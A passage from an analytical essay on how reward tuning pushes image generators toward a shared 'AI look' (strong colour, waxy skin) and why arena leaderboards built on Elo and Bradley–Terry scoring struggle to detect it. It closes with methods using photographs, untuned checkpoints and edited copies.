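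The evidence on smoothness is mixed. Shen and colleagues cite two works for it, one from Krea and one from Ba's group, which offers its own reward models as a remedy. *Follow-Your-Preference* reports the opposite for HPSv2, which it found scores richly detailed images higher. Shen and colleagues also have some evidence from people. They tuned a generator on PickScore in three ways and, for 200 prompts, asked annotators which result was worst for being too saturated, too smooth or short of detail. Annotators picked the version tuned only on the last stages of image-making far more often than the others. That makes sense because those stages settle texture and colour, but the question combined the three faults, so the answers don't show which ones annotators saw. In the same study, annotators also gave three of the five versions tuned on HPS fewer top marks for realism than they gave the original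 generator.

### The "AI look" according to its competitors

Developers of image generators say that the shared look is real. Black Forest Labs and Krea released a joint generator, FLUX.1 Krea, on July 31, 2025. The Decoder's *BFL and Krea release FLUX.1 Krea* quotes a promise of no "AI look" and no blown-out highlights. When Krea (2026) launched its next generator the following May, it complained that most image models steer users towards something "polished, safe, and nice".

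Both companies were selling a fix, and neither announcement includes measurements of how saturated other companies' images are. The most credible part of Krea's account is about its own work, because it is an awkward admission. Lee and colleagues say that high saturation and texture problems were prevalent in their early checkpoints, and that they corrected them with a small hand-picked set of images before any preference or reward tuning began. This suggests that reward tuning is not the only source of the look.

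### Generators still look different

Tuning has not made all generators alike, since it is easy to tell from an image which one made it. *Text-to-Image Models Leave Identifiable Signatures* reports a test with more than 150,000 images from 19 generators and 280 prompts. A simple classifier identified the source with high accuracy from CLIP's numerical summary of each image. *Identifying Models Behind Text-to-Image Leaderboards* (2026) attributes this to the fact that images from one generator for the same prompt usually differ less than images from different generators, which vary in composition, palette and fine texture.

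Some of those habits are the same ones a shared drift would involve. *Fingerprints Run in the Family* (2026) averaged the images that each of 12 generators made from captions of real photographs, and found that some generators were consistently darker and others brighter. When ten of them made images from a second set of captions, their order by brightness was nearly the same, with a rank correlation of 0.93. *Probing Visual Idiosyncrasies in Text-to-Image Models* (2026) compares four open generators using AI-written captions of their images. Words such as "warm" and "dreamy" helped to identify HunyuanImage, and "dark" helped to identify Qwen-Image. The study used one default setting for each generator and did not alter any images to confirm which properties mattered.

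Being able to tell generators apart doesn't rule out a shared drift. Their images can all be more saturated than photographs even if one generator's are warmer and another's are darker. Telling them apart does rule out every generator having the same style, and it makes exactly equal drifts unlikely.

The rewards' effects on generators are better evidence that they diverge. When Ba and colleagues tuned a generator on CLIP alone, its CLIP score rose by 7.3% over 400 steps while its HPS score fell by 2.8%. According to *Follow-Your-Preference*, PickScore pulls generators towards muted colour and HPSv2 towards vivid colour. The same study found that PickScore suited a generator whose pictures were already vibrant, while HPSv2 suited one whose pictures were plain. Ma and colleagues tuned one generator on four reward models with identical settings and saw less overoptimisation with their own model,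 HPSv3, than with the three older ones.

Even the same training data can have opposite effects on two generators. Chen and colleagues report results for two generations of Stable Diffusion, each tuned on the same 851,000 preference pairs. On DeQA, an automatic measure of image quality, the older model's score rose from 3.70 to 3.78 and the newer model's fell from 4.09 to 3.96. Generators are therefore likely to share some drifts to different degrees, so the evaluator has to measure each feature in both of the generators being compared.

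### Measuring the drift

*Fingerprints Run in the Family* pairs every generated image with a matching photograph, which makes it a good template. The evaluator takes a few hundred captioned photographs and has both generators make an image from each caption, along with the untuned checkpoints if they are available. All the files should have the same dimensions and compression, since either can change fine texture.

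Suppose the evaluator measures average colour strength and gets these invented figures:

| | Photographs | Untuned checkpoint | Tuned generator | Change from tuning | Excess over photographs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Generator A | 20 | 24 | 31 | +7 | +11 |
| Generator B | 20 | 22 | 28 | +6 | +8 |

Tuning strengthened the colours of both generators by at least 6 units, so they share a drift. Their colours were already stronger than those of the photographs before tuning. If people's dislike of strong colour grows in proportion to the excess, votes between A and B can reflect only the 3 units by which A exceeds B, not the 8 units of excess they share. To check whether the 3-unit gap is due to the choice of captions, the evaluator can calculate the difference between A and B for each caption. If those differences have a standard deviation of 10, their average over 400 captions has a standard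 error of 0.5, so a gap of 3 is very unlikely to be due to chance.

The evaluator should also repeat the comparison for each type of subject, since drifts that match on average may not match on portraits.

**Chroma.** Chroma is the strength of a colour, or its distance from grey. A quick substitute is the saturation formula that *When and How Human Curation Backfires* uses in its colour rewards. For a pixel with red, green and blue values between 0 and 1,

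saturation = (largest value − smallest value) / largest value

A strong red pixel with values of 0.9, 0.3 and 0.3 has the same saturation, 0.67, as a nearly black one with values of 0.03, 0.01 and 0.01, so shadows can inflate the average saturation. Chroma in the CIELAB colour space, which approximates human vision, largely avoids this. Chroma is the square root of a² + b², where a runs from green to red and b from blue to yellow.

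Average chroma ignores hue, so a red cast and a purple cast can have the same value. The averages of a and b will distinguish them. Overexposure is harder to catch, because blown-out highlights are white and lower the average chroma. Counting the pixels close to pure white detects it.

**High-frequency energy** reflects the fine detail in an image, meaning rapid changes in brightness from one pixel to the next. Chen and colleagues measure it with the variance of the Laplacian, a filter that compares each pixel with its immediate neighbours. The filter gives values near zero on a smooth cheek and large values at pores, hairs and edges, so a low variance means a smooth image.

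A blurred background also lowers the variance, though it may be a good choice for a portrait. Noise and stripes raise it. Lee and colleagues saw high-frequency artefacts appear late in preference tuning, so an image that has lost pores and gained stripes could have a normal variance. Measuring the whole image can also hide a change in a small area. Suppose skin accounts for a tenth of a portrait's high-frequency energy and tuning removes half of that. The total falls by only 5%, and a 6% increase in the energy of hair and fabric would hide the loss. An evaluator checking for waxy skin should measure the skin alone.

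**Local contrast.** The evaluator splits the image into small patches and divides each patch's standard deviation of brightness by its average brightness. This picks up flat or exaggerated shading that is too broad for the Laplacian to detect. But a highlight on a waxy forehead also increases local contrast, so a glossy face without pores can score as high as a real one. A street in hard sunlight also has more local contrast than the same street under cloud, and captions seldom mention the weather.

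Comparing a generator with its untuned checkpoint isolates the effect of tuning, but it misses any drift that came earlier from the training images, as the saturation in Krea's early checkpoints did. The checkpoint may also lack a component that the public version has, such as a second model that rewrites users' short prompts into detailed ones. Lee and colleagues describe such a model and found that it can settle into a single house style, so some of a public generator's look may come from words the user never typed.

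Comparing generated images with photographs reveals drift from any source, but the result depends on which photographs the evaluator picks. Chen and colleagues trained on professional photographs and kept only those with above-average colourfulness, which was reasonable for their purpose. If an evaluator measured oversaturation against that collection, vivid generators would look normal. Ordinary snapshots have the opposite bias, since many are duller than anything a user would ask for. Using both kinds gives the evaluator a range. If a generator's colours are stronger than those of the professional photographs, good lighting is unlikely to be the only explanation.

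Reward scores can miss a drift, so the images themselves need to be measured. Ba and colleagues followed one prompt through a tuning run in which human experts saw failures caused by HPS from step 200 onwards. Neither the average scores of four reward models nor their spread showed a clear break at that step.

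## Reading an arena leaderboard

Most people see head-to-head votes as scores on a leaderboard. A drift that every generator shares cancels out of those scores, as it does in a single vote. But arenas differ in who votes, which prompts they use and which voting options they offer, and some of these differences affect what a reader could learn about drift.

### How three arenas turn votes into scores

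On Arena, formerly LMArena, visitors write their own prompts. The site sends each prompt to two generators, hides their names until the visitor votes, and then draws a new pair. According to Arena's *FAQ*, only votes cast while the names are hidden count towards the ranking.

Arena also used a language model to filter out about 15% of the more than 4 million prompts it analysed, including requests for a written CV or a video. It sorted prompts into seven overlapping categories, each with its own leaderboard. About 43% of prompts ask for photorealistic or cinematic pictures. In January 2026, Alibaba's Qwen-Image-2512 ranked 13th overall but 6th for portraits, so the portrait leaderboard is a better starting point for a reader who cares about how skin is rendered.

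Arena fits a Bradley–Terry model to the votes. LMArena's *Arena-Rank*, which announces the code for this, mentions a reweighting step to treat generators with few votes fairly. The site shows each generator's score with a rank spread, which Arena defines as the best and worst rank the generator could hold, given all the generators' confidence intervals. The fit also needs a convention for its zero point, but neither the FAQ nor the code announcement names a generator with a fixed score.

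Artificial Analysis, a company that tests AI models, leaves less up to the voter. Its *Image Generation Benchmarking Methodology* describes prompts written to cover every combination of ten uses, such as advertising or film, and nine capabilities, such as lighting or human anatomy. New generators appear more often at first, and in some studies generators with similar scores meet more often. Screened evaluators see short hints about what the prompt tests and must spend a minimum time on both pictures before picking the one they prefer. The company calculates scores from all the votes at once and fixes the score of FLUX.2 [dev], a generator from Black Forest Labs, at 1,000.

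A hint about texture may make evaluators look at the skin, but they still have only the other picture to compare it with. Artificial Analysis also replaces prompts every month, and it flags a prompt for retirement if the higher-ranked generator wins on it no more often than chance. Suppose a prompt asks for a close-up of an old man's cheek and every generator returns the same smooth skin. The votes split evenly, and the prompt is retired. The same would happen to a prompt that every generator handles perfectly. The rule is a sensible way to save votes, but it can discard prompts on which a shared drift has wiped out the differences between generators.

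Alibaba AI Arena began as a test for Alibaba's own generator. *Qwen-Image Technical Report* (2025) describes how the site picks two generators at random, gives them the same prompt and shows the results without names. More than 200 people from various professions judged the first rounds, and the site later opened to the public. *Z-Image* (2025), a report on another generator in this arena, lists coherence, detail, match to the prompt and artistic quality as the criteria evaluators should weigh. The site reports a generator's score only after at least 10,000 comparisons, according to the survey *Visual Generation in the New Era* (2026).

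The scores are on an Elo scale. In the standings that *Z-Image* reproduces, Qwen-Image has 1,008 points but won only 41% of its votes, so a score of about 1,000 there doesn't mean a generator wins half the time.

### What a 50-point lead means

The Elo scale converts any lead into a predicted share of the votes between two generators:

| Lead in points | Predicted share of votes for the leader |
|---|---|
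| 4 | 50.6% |
| 50 | 57% |
| 100 | 64% |
| 191 | 75% |
| 400 | 91% |

When one generator leads another by 50 points, about four voters in seven prefer its picture. That's a real advantage for a company choosing a supplier, but it's smaller than one just noticeable difference, a 75% majority, which takes a lead of 191 points.

Small leads mean very little. In LMArena's *Text-to-Image Arena* (2025), the entries in places 5 to 12 on the overall board of December 16, 2025, were within 13 points of one another, and the fifth-place entry had a rank spread of 4th to 10th.

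Scores from different leaderboards aren't comparable. Qwen-Image scored 1,008 on Alibaba AI Arena in late 2025, while Artificial Analysis' Chinese-language page on the model lists a score of 883. The two sites have different prompts, voters, rival models and zero points, so the lower score doesn't necessarily mean the pictures got worse.

### Why the top score keeps rising

An OpenAI generator led Arena's overall board in December 2025 with 1,264 points. By August 2026, a score of 1,263 ranked only fifth, according to an Arena post that traeai reproduced. On November 29, GPT-Image-2.5 Sunburst led the board for art prompts alone with 1,422 points, ahead of 87 other entries (Arena, 2026). Readers may naturally conclude from these scores that pictures have become much better.

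The rise does show that voters prefer the newcomers to the generators they are compared with. It doesn't show how good any of the pictures are, because each score only measures a distance from other scores. Those distances can also change while every generator stays the same. When Arena removed its noisy prompts and recalculated, strong generators gained points and weak ones lost them. Arena's explanation is that votes on meaningless prompts are close to random and had pulled all the scores towards the middle.

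Scores can also fall. OpenAI's first-placed entry had 1,264 points from 8,871 votes in December. Five weeks later, Arena (2026) listed the company's leading entry at 1,238 points from 45,800 votes. Between those dates, the site also changed how it filtered votes. Neither score measures whether the entry's colours look natural.

A preference for the drift itself could also raise the top score. Suppose each new generator is slightly more vivid than the last and scores 50 points higher for that reason alone. Five releases after the first, the top score is 250 points higher, and the Bradley–Terry model predicts that the newest generator would win 81% of votes against the first. People who saw those two side by side might find the newest one garish. But if the site mostly pairs generators with similar scores, few people will see that pairing, and the estimate will depend mostly on the narrow wins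 between successive releases.

Developers have a reason to follow voters' taste closely. They can test unreleased versions on Arena under code names, and according to the FAQ, companies try many variations to find the best one. The version a company releases is then more likely to have whatever voters like a little more, for good reasons or bad.

### Ties and "both are bad"

The basic Bradley–Terry model doesn't allow for votes that pick no winner. An analyst can drop these votes or count each as half a win for each side, but both methods lose information about a shared drift.

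Suppose 100 people compare A with B. Forty pick A, 30 pick B, and 30 choose neither. If the analyst drops those 30 votes, A leads by 50 Elo points. If the analyst counts each of them as half a win for both generators, A has 55 wins to B's 45 and leads by 35 points. Under either method, A's lead is the same whether those 30 people loved both pictures or hated both.

Suppose both generators' pictures then become so waxy that 65 people reject both, while 20 pick A and 15 pick B. The people who choose still favour A by four to three, but when the rejections count as half-wins, A's lead falls to 17 points. Someone reading the leaderboard would conclude that B was catching up, when most voters had rejected both.

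It is harder to establish whether image arenas give both pictures half a win when a voter rejects them. Artificial Analysis doesn't have the problem in this form because its evaluators pick one picture, but they also can't reject both. *Visual Generation in the New Era* describes arenas in general as letting users declare a tie. BudgetPixel's *Arena prompts and methodology*, the rules of a small commercial image arena, lists four buttons: A, B, tie and both bad. Neither Arena's FAQ nor the announcement of its ranking code gives the value of a tie or a "both are bad" vote on the image board. Half-win scoring of rejected pictures is therefore a risk to check for on each image leaderboard, because some may not have it.

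NVIDIA's tool for running arenas of images, video or text uses a different scoring rule, in which a slight preference counts for less than a clear one and a "both bad" vote lowers both generators' ratings. This keeps some of the information that half-wins lose. But if every generator in the pool had the same drift and drew the same number of rejections, all the ratings would fall together and the ranking would not change, so only someone tracking the level of the ratings could notice.

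Stanford AIMS Lab's *Arena 140K*, a record of one public release of Arena's chatbot votes, lists ties and mutual rejections as separate outcomes. But Stanford's own table codes a tie as 0.5 and a mutual rejection as 0, the same as a loss, so anyone who works from that table alone can't tell a mutual rejection from a loss.

### Older and less tuned generators in the pool

The strongest objection to this argument is that arenas don't compare only the latest tuned generators. Arena's art board of November 2026 still included DALL-E 3 in 82nd place, Stable Diffusion 3.5 Large in 83rd and BAGEL in 88th and last. If some of these have less of the drift, the whole pool doesn't share it, and votes in matchups with them should reflect, at least slightly, what people think of the drift.

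Arena's image leaderboard includes some generators without preference tuning. Mannering and colleagues checked the documentation of all 18 open-weight generators on it in August 2026. Ten had had some form of preference tuning, three had not, and the documentation didn't settle the question for the other five. A site that calculates ratings from all its votes together connects the untuned generators to the newest ones, even if the two are rarely paired.

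The three untuned generators ranked last among the 18. They also differ from the leaders in age, size and training data, and any of those could explain their rank, so the ranking doesn't prove that people like the results of tuning.

The same problem affects reading drift from the gap between new and old generators. Suppose a new tuned generator leads an old untuned one by 250 points. It may be 250 points better at following prompts and drawing hands, with voters not minding its waxy skin, or it may be 406 points better at those things and lose 156 for the skin. Either way, the new generator is expected to win 81% of the votes. Comparing it with the old generator does make the penalty count in the vote, but combines it with the effects of everything else that has changed.

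Developers' announcements show how much else changes between versions. Microsoft AI's *MAI-Image-2.5 launches at No. 3 on Arena* (2026) credits the generator with better text rendering, illustration and commercial imagery than its predecessor. Three months later, Microsoft AI's *MAI-Image-2.6 launches at No. 2 on Arena* (2026) reported a further gain of 79 points overall and 91 in text rendering. A 79-point gain means voters would pick the newer version about 61% of the time. That gain could include a penalty for colour or texture that better lettering outweighed.

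Category leaderboards can narrow this down a little. Waxy skin should lose a generator more votes on portraits than on text rendering, so an analyst could check whether tuned generators have a smaller lead over untuned ones on portraits. If they do, voters may dislike the skin, or the old generators may already have been fairly good at faces and very bad at lettering.

An untuned generator can also have drift, as the saturation in Krea's early checkpoints shows. If the old generator has half as much drift as the new one, votes between the two can reflect at most the other half.

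Older generators also drop out of arenas. When Artificial Analysis opened its arena in 2024, it still included DALL·E 2 and reported that voters picked it less than 25% of the time. Under its current rules, the company removes from the leaderboard any generator that it no longer maintains. BudgetPixel gives priority to pairs with the fewest votes and then to those with the closest ratings. Such rules make sense for ranking the leaders, but they make direct votes between the newest and oldest generators scarcer. A cleaner comparison would pair a new picture with an old or untuned one that differs in little besides the drift, and arenas don't set out to provide such pairs.

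### Attractive faces and simulated Elo scores

Mannering and colleagues tested people directly for a related problem. They recruited 51 participants and excluded four who withdrew consent or didn't finish. Each of the remaining 47 ranked 20 sets of four faces. Half the faces were real photographs from CelebA-HQ, a collection of celebrity portraits, and half came from a generator specialised in such faces. The researchers told participants that all the faces were AI-generated and revealed the truth only at the end.

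Some participants ranked the images by "image fidelity/quality" and others by "aesthetic preference". Afterwards they rated each face from 0 to 100 for attractiveness, trustworthiness and familiarity.

The main test used only the two real photographs in each set, since neither could have a generator's artefacts. Participants tended to give the higher rank to the face they found more attractive, whether they were asked about fidelity (p = 0.0018) or aesthetics (p = 0.0006). Asking about fidelity instead of aesthetics weakened this tendency (p = 0.028) but didn't remove it.

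To see how this could affect a leaderboard, the researchers turned the rankings into matches between a "real" team and a "generated" team. They started both teams at 1,500 points and ran the matches in 10,000 random orders. In one version, they took the less attractive photograph and the more attractive generated face from each set, with average attractiveness ratings of 34.1 and 67.9. In the other, they took the more attractive photograph and the less attractive generated face, with average ratings of 63.5 and 53.7.

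| Instruction | Lead of attractive generated faces over less attractive photographs | Lead of attractive photographs over less attractive generated faces |
|---|---|---|
| Fidelity | 117 | −3 |
| Aesthetic preference | 131 | 24 |
| All participants | 124 | 12 |

A lead of 124 points means that the generated faces would win about two out of three votes against real photographs. The lead in the second column is much smaller, but so is the attractiveness gap, at 9.8 rating points compared with 33.8 in the first. If each rating point were worth the same number of Elo points, both overall results would fit about 3 Elo points per rating point, plus an advantage of about 19 Elo points for the generated faces. Two results can't test that assumption, but they make it doubtful that being a real photograph helped much.

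The printed margins of error, 0.6 points, reflect only the random order of the matches. Another 47 participants might have produced quite different leads. Participants rated attractiveness after ranking the same faces, so a high rank may have raised the later rating. Mannering and colleagues describe the simulation as a constructed scenario that reveals a weakness, not as a measurement of any existing leaderboard.

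This is bias rather than blindness, because one team was more attractive than the other and the votes responded strongly to the difference. If the teams had been equally attractive, the votes would have shown no effect of attractiveness.

But one fault can lead to the other. In a separate experiment, the researchers gave three generators the prompt "a photo of an unattractive face" and adjusted the random noise from which each image starts to raise the image's score on the reward model HPSv2.1. An automatic classifier then scored attractiveness from 0 to 1. The average rose from 0.15 to 0.87 for PixArt-α and from 0.49 to 0.69 for SDXL-Turbo. SD-Turbo's faces also became more attractive. No people judged these pictures, but if developers push several generators the same way, a trait that once won votes becomes one that they all have. The trait then no longer raises any generator's rank, though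 it remains in the pictures.

### Would style control work for images?

Arena has met a similar problem with chatbots, where voters may favour an answer for its length or formatting. Its remedy, style control, adds measured features of the two answers to the Bradley–Terry model, so that the fit can estimate how much each feature affects votes and remove that effect from the scores. In *Statistical Extensions of the Bradley-Terry and Elo Models*, Angelopoulos, Chiang and Patil describe extensions of the basic model that Arena's researchers have developed.

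For images, the site could use the earlier formula for unequal drift, which adds w(xA − xB) to the difference in latent quality. Here x would be a measurement of each picture, such as its average chroma, and the fit would estimate w along with the latent qualities. The adjusted scores predict how the generators would rank if their pictures had the same chroma.

The statistics don't prevent this, but Arena's *Leaderboard Changelog* (2026) suggests it would take new work. In August 2025 the site returned its board for search-based answers to the ordinary model, because style affected votes there differently than in chat. In May 2026 it added corrections to its text, vision, search and document boards, but not its image board, for two new biases, one of them a tendency to favour the answer on the left.

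The estimate of w also depends on variation within each generator's output. If every picture from A had exactly 3 units more chroma than B's picture for the same prompt, and every other generator had a similarly fixed level, the fit couldn't separate the effect of colour from other differences between generators. It needs the gap in chroma to vary from prompt to prompt. With real generators it does, though an unusually vivid picture may be unusual in other ways too.

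Anyone adjusting a leaderboard for style would also have to decide what counts as style. Strong colour suits a neon sign but not a foggy field. Fine texture is often a sign of quality, so adjusting for it would take away points that a generator had earned. Controlling for the attractiveness of faces is easier to defend, at least when the prompt doesn't ask for beauty.

Style control could be useful where the drift is unequal. The two generators, A and B, had average chromas of 31 and 28, against 20 for photographs. If each unit of chroma lowers the log-odds of winning by 0.05, A's extra 3 units lower its rating by about 26 points relative to B, and style control would correct for this. But both generators also share 8 units of chroma that photographs lack. If the same rate applied, those units would lower each generator's rating by about 69 points, and style control would not correct for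 any of it, because xA − xB is 3 whether the levels are 31 and 28 or 23 and 20.

Mannering and colleagues tried a similar correction on reward models, which score pictures one at a time. For each generator, they estimated how a reward score changed with a face's attractiveness and then removed that relationship. For faces from Stable Diffusion 3.5, the correlation between attractiveness and the HPSv3 score fell from 0.33 to 0.09. This correction also relies on variation, because if a generator made every face equally attractive, there would be no relationship to estimate.

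Multiplying the estimated 0.05 by the 8 units may misstate the effect of the shared part. The 8 comes from measuring photographs, while the 0.05 comes from votes between pictures that are mostly more vivid than photographs. People may welcome extra colour up to a chroma of 25 and dislike it only beyond that. If no generator on the board makes pictures below 28, an analyst can't tell from its votes where the change happens.

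## Adding real, untuned and corrected images to the comparison

To find out what people think of colours weaker than any generator on a leaderboard produces, someone has to add a picture with such colours to the comparison. It can be a photograph or a picture from a generator's untuned checkpoint. An editor can also remove the drift from a generated picture, or add it to a photograph and have people compare the result with the original.

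The Bradley–Terry model shows how these comparisons differ. Let a be A's latent quality without the drift, and d the reduction in quality the drift causes. Let p be a photograph's latent quality. Let u be the untuned checkpoint's latent quality without drift, and e the reduction caused by any drift it already had.

| Vote | Predicted log-odds | What decides the vote |
|---|---|---|
| A against B, with equal drift | a − b | Everything except the drift |
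| A against a photograph | (a − p) − d | The drift and every other difference |
| A against its untuned checkpoint | (a − u) − (d − e) | What tuning improved, less the drift it added |
| A against its corrected copy | −d | The drift |
| A photograph with the drift added against the untouched photograph | −d, if the drift costs a photograph as much | The drift |

If waxy skin lowers A's score by 0.9, A should win 29% of votes against its corrected copy, or against a photograph that equals it in everything except skin. But if the photograph's composition is also better by 0.5, A should win only 20%, and someone who sees only that figure can't tell how much of A's deficit is due to the skin.

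### Generators against photographs

*RealGen* (Ye, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) compared generators with each other and with photographs. The team collected 1,000 captioned photographs from the internet, including free photo sites, with extra portraits because users often ask for them. The generators made pictures from the captions. GPT-5, an OpenAI model that can process images, then picked the more realistic picture in each pair, with at least 3,000 random pairings for each generator.

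| Generator | Wins against other open generators | Wins against photographs |
|---|---|---|
| FLUX.1 Kontext | 20.4% | 3.7% |
| FLUX.1-dev | 43.6% | 12.6% |
| Qwen-Image | 47.4% | 18.3% |
| SD-3.5-Large | 55.6% | 23.8% |
| SRPO | 64.3% | 40.7% |
| FLUX.1 Krea | 66.4% | 37.6% |
| RealGen | 74.8% | 43.4% |
| RealGen with rewritten prompts | 84.9% | 50.2% |
| Average of all eleven, including three not shown | 50.0% | 22.8% |

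SD-3.5-Large beat the other generators more often than not but lost to photographs three times out of four. The first column can't show this weakness because when eleven generators compete only with each other and meet equally often, their win rates must average 50%, however fake the pictures look. The second average can differ from 50% because the photographs come from outside the group.

Adding the photographs hardly changed the ranking of the eleven generators. The two columns put them in the same order, except that SRPO and FLUX.1 Krea swap places. The photographs are therefore little help in choosing between these generators, but they are needed to judge whether the generated pictures pass for real.

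All the win rates in the main paper come from GPT-5's judgments. The paper gives no human figures and refers readers to a supplement for human evaluations. GPT-5 may react to traces in a file that people can't see, or miss faults that people can see. The generators date from 2025 or earlier, and newer ones may produce images closer to photographs.

Realism also varied across the group. SRPO (Shen and colleagues' method), FLUX.1 Krea and RealGen were all built to produce realistic images, and all three did well in both columns. RealGen is FLUX.1-dev trained further with a reward for fooling detectors of AI images. Votes between the generators can show these differences, but not the lack of realism that remains in even the best of them.

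The results for preference tuning are harder to explain. Tuning FLUX.1-dev on PickScore raised its win rate against photographs from 12.6% to 23.0%, and tuning on HPSv2.1 raised it to 19.1%, so losses to photographs don't simply measure the harm from such tuning. Ye and colleagues still saw oily skin and a tendency towards cartoonish or artistic styles in both tuned versions. Perhaps better composition or fewer malformed hands outweighed the skin, or GPT-5 and the reward models may score some of the same features highly. RealGen's training also begins with a stage that uses mostly photographs, before any reward is applied. If the PickScore and HPSv2.1 versions went through that stage too, part of their gain may come from it.

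Other scores moved in the opposite direction. When GPT-5 judged pictures one at a time, it gave the HPSv2.1 version a realism score of 39.0 and the original FLUX.1-dev 43.0, so it ranked the HPSv2.1 version ahead of the original or behind it depending on how the researchers asked. A detector that played no part in the training also rated both tuned versions less realistic than the original.

Human judgments show the same pattern, though for simpler generators. In *TRIG* (Xu, Cui and colleagues, 2026), 24 people each judged 200 pairs of pictures, choosing the one with the more realistic surface texture, such as fur, skin or foliage. The pictures came from eight research generators and two sets of photographs. Both pictures in a pair showed the same type of object and measured 256 by 256 pixels. Both sets of photographs won well over half their comparisons. The generators' win rates clustered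 at or below half, with overlapping margins of error.

In comparisons between the generators DiT and StyleGAN-XL, people picked DiT 42 times, StyleGAN-XL 16 times, and a tie 44 times. Participants were told to press the tie button both when two pictures looked equally real and when they looked equally fake, so these ties are as ambiguous as those in an arena.

Several participants said that when both pictures looked clearly fake, they judged the content instead, though they had been told to judge texture. The imaginary voter did the same with the two waxy portraits. These eight generators had no reward tuning, so the study can't show what tuning does. But it does show that people could easily tell photographs from generated pictures but struggled to rank the generators.

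### More realistic or better?

Whether a photograph beats a generated picture can depend on whether people are asked to choose the more realistic one or the one they like more. In *Visual Verity in AI-Generated Imagery*, Aziz, Rehman and colleagues (2024) gave people a questionnaire about photographs and pictures from DALL-E 2, DALL-E 3, GLIDE and Stable Diffusion. The photographs scored higher for photorealism and for matching their captions, while the generated pictures scored higher for image quality. The photographs were less saturated and less bright than the generated pictures.

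These generators are old, and the one photograph that Aziz and colleagues print comes from MS-COCO, a collection of everyday scenes. Better photographs might have won on quality too. Still, the result shows that a generator isn't necessarily defective because it loses to a photograph. Someone making a travel poster may want a bluer sea than a camera would record, but the same exaggerated color would be a problem for a company that sells pictures of hotel rooms.

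Ma and colleagues added photographs to HPDv3, the dataset behind HPSv3, to show a reward model what the best pictures look like. The dataset's predecessor contained about 28,000 real images, but they considered these too poor for that purpose. They gathered about 5 million images from the internet and scored them with their own aesthetic model, because the usual public one strongly favored oil paintings. They kept the top 10% in each category, which left 57,759. A vision-language model captioned these, and generators made pictures from the captions in the same shape as the photographs.

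Annotators were told to weigh detail, artistry and aesthetics, ignore image size and choose the image they preferred. These instructions suit a preference model, but when a photograph wins, the vote doesn't separate the effect of its natural texture from that of the photographer's skill, which choosing the top 10% ensured. The researchers also trained HPSv3 without newly annotated pairs that had less than 95% confidence in the annotators' choice. This removed unreliable labels, along with any pair in which a photograph only narrowly beat a generated picture.

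An evaluator looking for drift should therefore ask different voters about realism and preference, so that one answer doesn't influence the other. Suppose people compare a generated landscape with a copy whose colours have been toned down. If the copy wins on both questions, the original's colours are a fault by either standard. If it wins on realism but loses on preference, people can see that the colours are unnatural and like them anyway. The developer then has to decide what the generator is for, which more votes won't settle. An even split on both questions means these voters either don't notice the difference or don't care about it.

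The wording of the question alone can't stop people from favouring attractive images. In Mannering and colleagues' experiment, participants favoured attractive faces even when they were supposed to be judging fidelity.

### The checkpoint from before tuning

The untuned checkpoint is a closer match for the tuned generator than any photograph, because the two have the same design and earlier training. A developer can also give them the same prompt and seed, the number that sets the random noise from which a picture starts. The two pictures may then have much the same layout if the tuning was light, but they often won't if it was heavy.

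People have already voted against overoptimised images in comparisons of this kind. But tuning usually also improves a generator, and voters will reward the improvement. In *How Many Samples Is RL Worth?* (2026), people checked whether a generator's pictures matched their prompts, both before and after the generator was tuned. A single picture matched its prompt for 41.2% of prompts before tuning and 68.0% after.

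Suppose voters always choose the correct picture when only one of the two is correct, and otherwise choose at random. The tuned generator then wins 63% of the votes. Now suppose that tuning also made skin waxy, so that the tuned generator wins only 29% of the votes when both pictures are correct or both are wrong. If the two versions succeed and fail independently, the tuned one still wins 54% overall. The developer would see a modest success and no sign of the waxy skin, which makes the generator lose most of the pairs where correctness can't decide.

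The remedy is to keep only pairs in which both pictures are correct. In the same study, people looked through up to eight untuned pictures for each prompt until they found a correct one. When the prompt didn't specify a position, they found one within three pictures 76% of the time, about as often as a single tuned picture was correct. When the prompt specified a position, they found one among eight for only 52% of prompts, while a single tuned picture was correct for 92%. An evaluator can therefore make several untuned pictures for each prompt and use the first correct one, but the pairs will no longer share a seed, and the test will lose many of the prompts that specify a position.

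If the tuned version loses among the correct pairs, the loss reflects both the drift and everything else that tuning changed about the picture. The drift may have reduced its votes even if it wins. Any drift that both versions had before tuning cancels out.

### Editing pictures in both directions

Only an edited copy can isolate one suspected artefact. Colour is the easiest artefact to edit. Generator A's pictures had an average chroma of 31, compared with 20 for photographs with the same captions. Multiplying every colour's chroma by 0.65 lowers the average to about 20 without moving anything in the picture.

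Toning down a generated picture's colours can also dull a red coat that the prompt asked for. An editor can limit this damage by matching each type of subject to photographs of that subject. The editor can also tone down some photographs by the same factor and have people vote between the originals and the duller copies. If people prefer the duller copy of the generated picture but the original version of the photograph, the generator's colours were too strong. If they prefer the duller copy both times, they may just like muted pictures.

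Over-smoothing is different because the lost detail can't be recovered. Software can add pores to waxy skin, but it has to invent them, so the corrected copy takes on the software's own style. If that copy loses the vote, people may have disliked the invented pores. The evaluator therefore has to smooth the skin in a real portrait instead and ask people to choose between the smoothed version and the original.

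An editor can give a real photograph waxy skin by selecting the skin and removing fine detail there until its high-frequency energy matches A's, leaving the eyes, hair and background untouched. Blurring the whole photograph would make the portrait look out of focus. Xu, Cui and colleagues worked region by region when they trained an automatic measure of texture. Real photographs often have blurred backgrounds, so they left natural blur alone and applied artificial blur within separate regions, regardless of how far away each region was. They also made versions that lost some fine detail without the even softness of a blur. In their example, which is only one picture scored by a computer, a photograph with a naturally blurred background scored 0.967 on the finished measure, and the score fell to 0.462 when they blurred the background further.

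Chen and colleagues also made damaged copies of photographs. Their software found the most eye-catching region of each photograph, and an old version of Stable Diffusion redrew it. They used 512 pairs of originals and copies to train a generator to prefer the originals. These pairs would be less useful for measuring drift, because a redrawn face may have a different expression as well as different skin.

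For colour, the evaluator can answer the question the leaderboard left open by adding the drift to photographs. Images from generators A and B both have 8 more units of chroma than photographs. If each extra unit lowers the log-odds of winning by 0.05, as in the style-control example, a photograph with a chroma of 20 should win 60% of votes against a copy raised to 28. The evaluator can also make copies at 22, 25 and 31 and have people compare neighbouring levels. If people like extra colour up to 25 and dislike it beyond that, the more vivid image will win the pairs up to 25 and lose the pairs above it.

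Fang, Jia and colleagues (2026), in *Too Vivid to Be Real?*, did something similar with reward models instead of people. They raised the saturation of real photographs and found that PickScore, ImageReward, HPSv3 and MPS consistently gave higher scores to unnaturally vivid versions. This is better evidence than example images, because only the colour of the photographs changed. It is also evidence against the report in *Follow-Your-Preference* that PickScore gives higher scores to muted colour. But it doesn't show which version people prefer. They might prefer the untouched photograph, in which case the reward models would push generators away from what people want.

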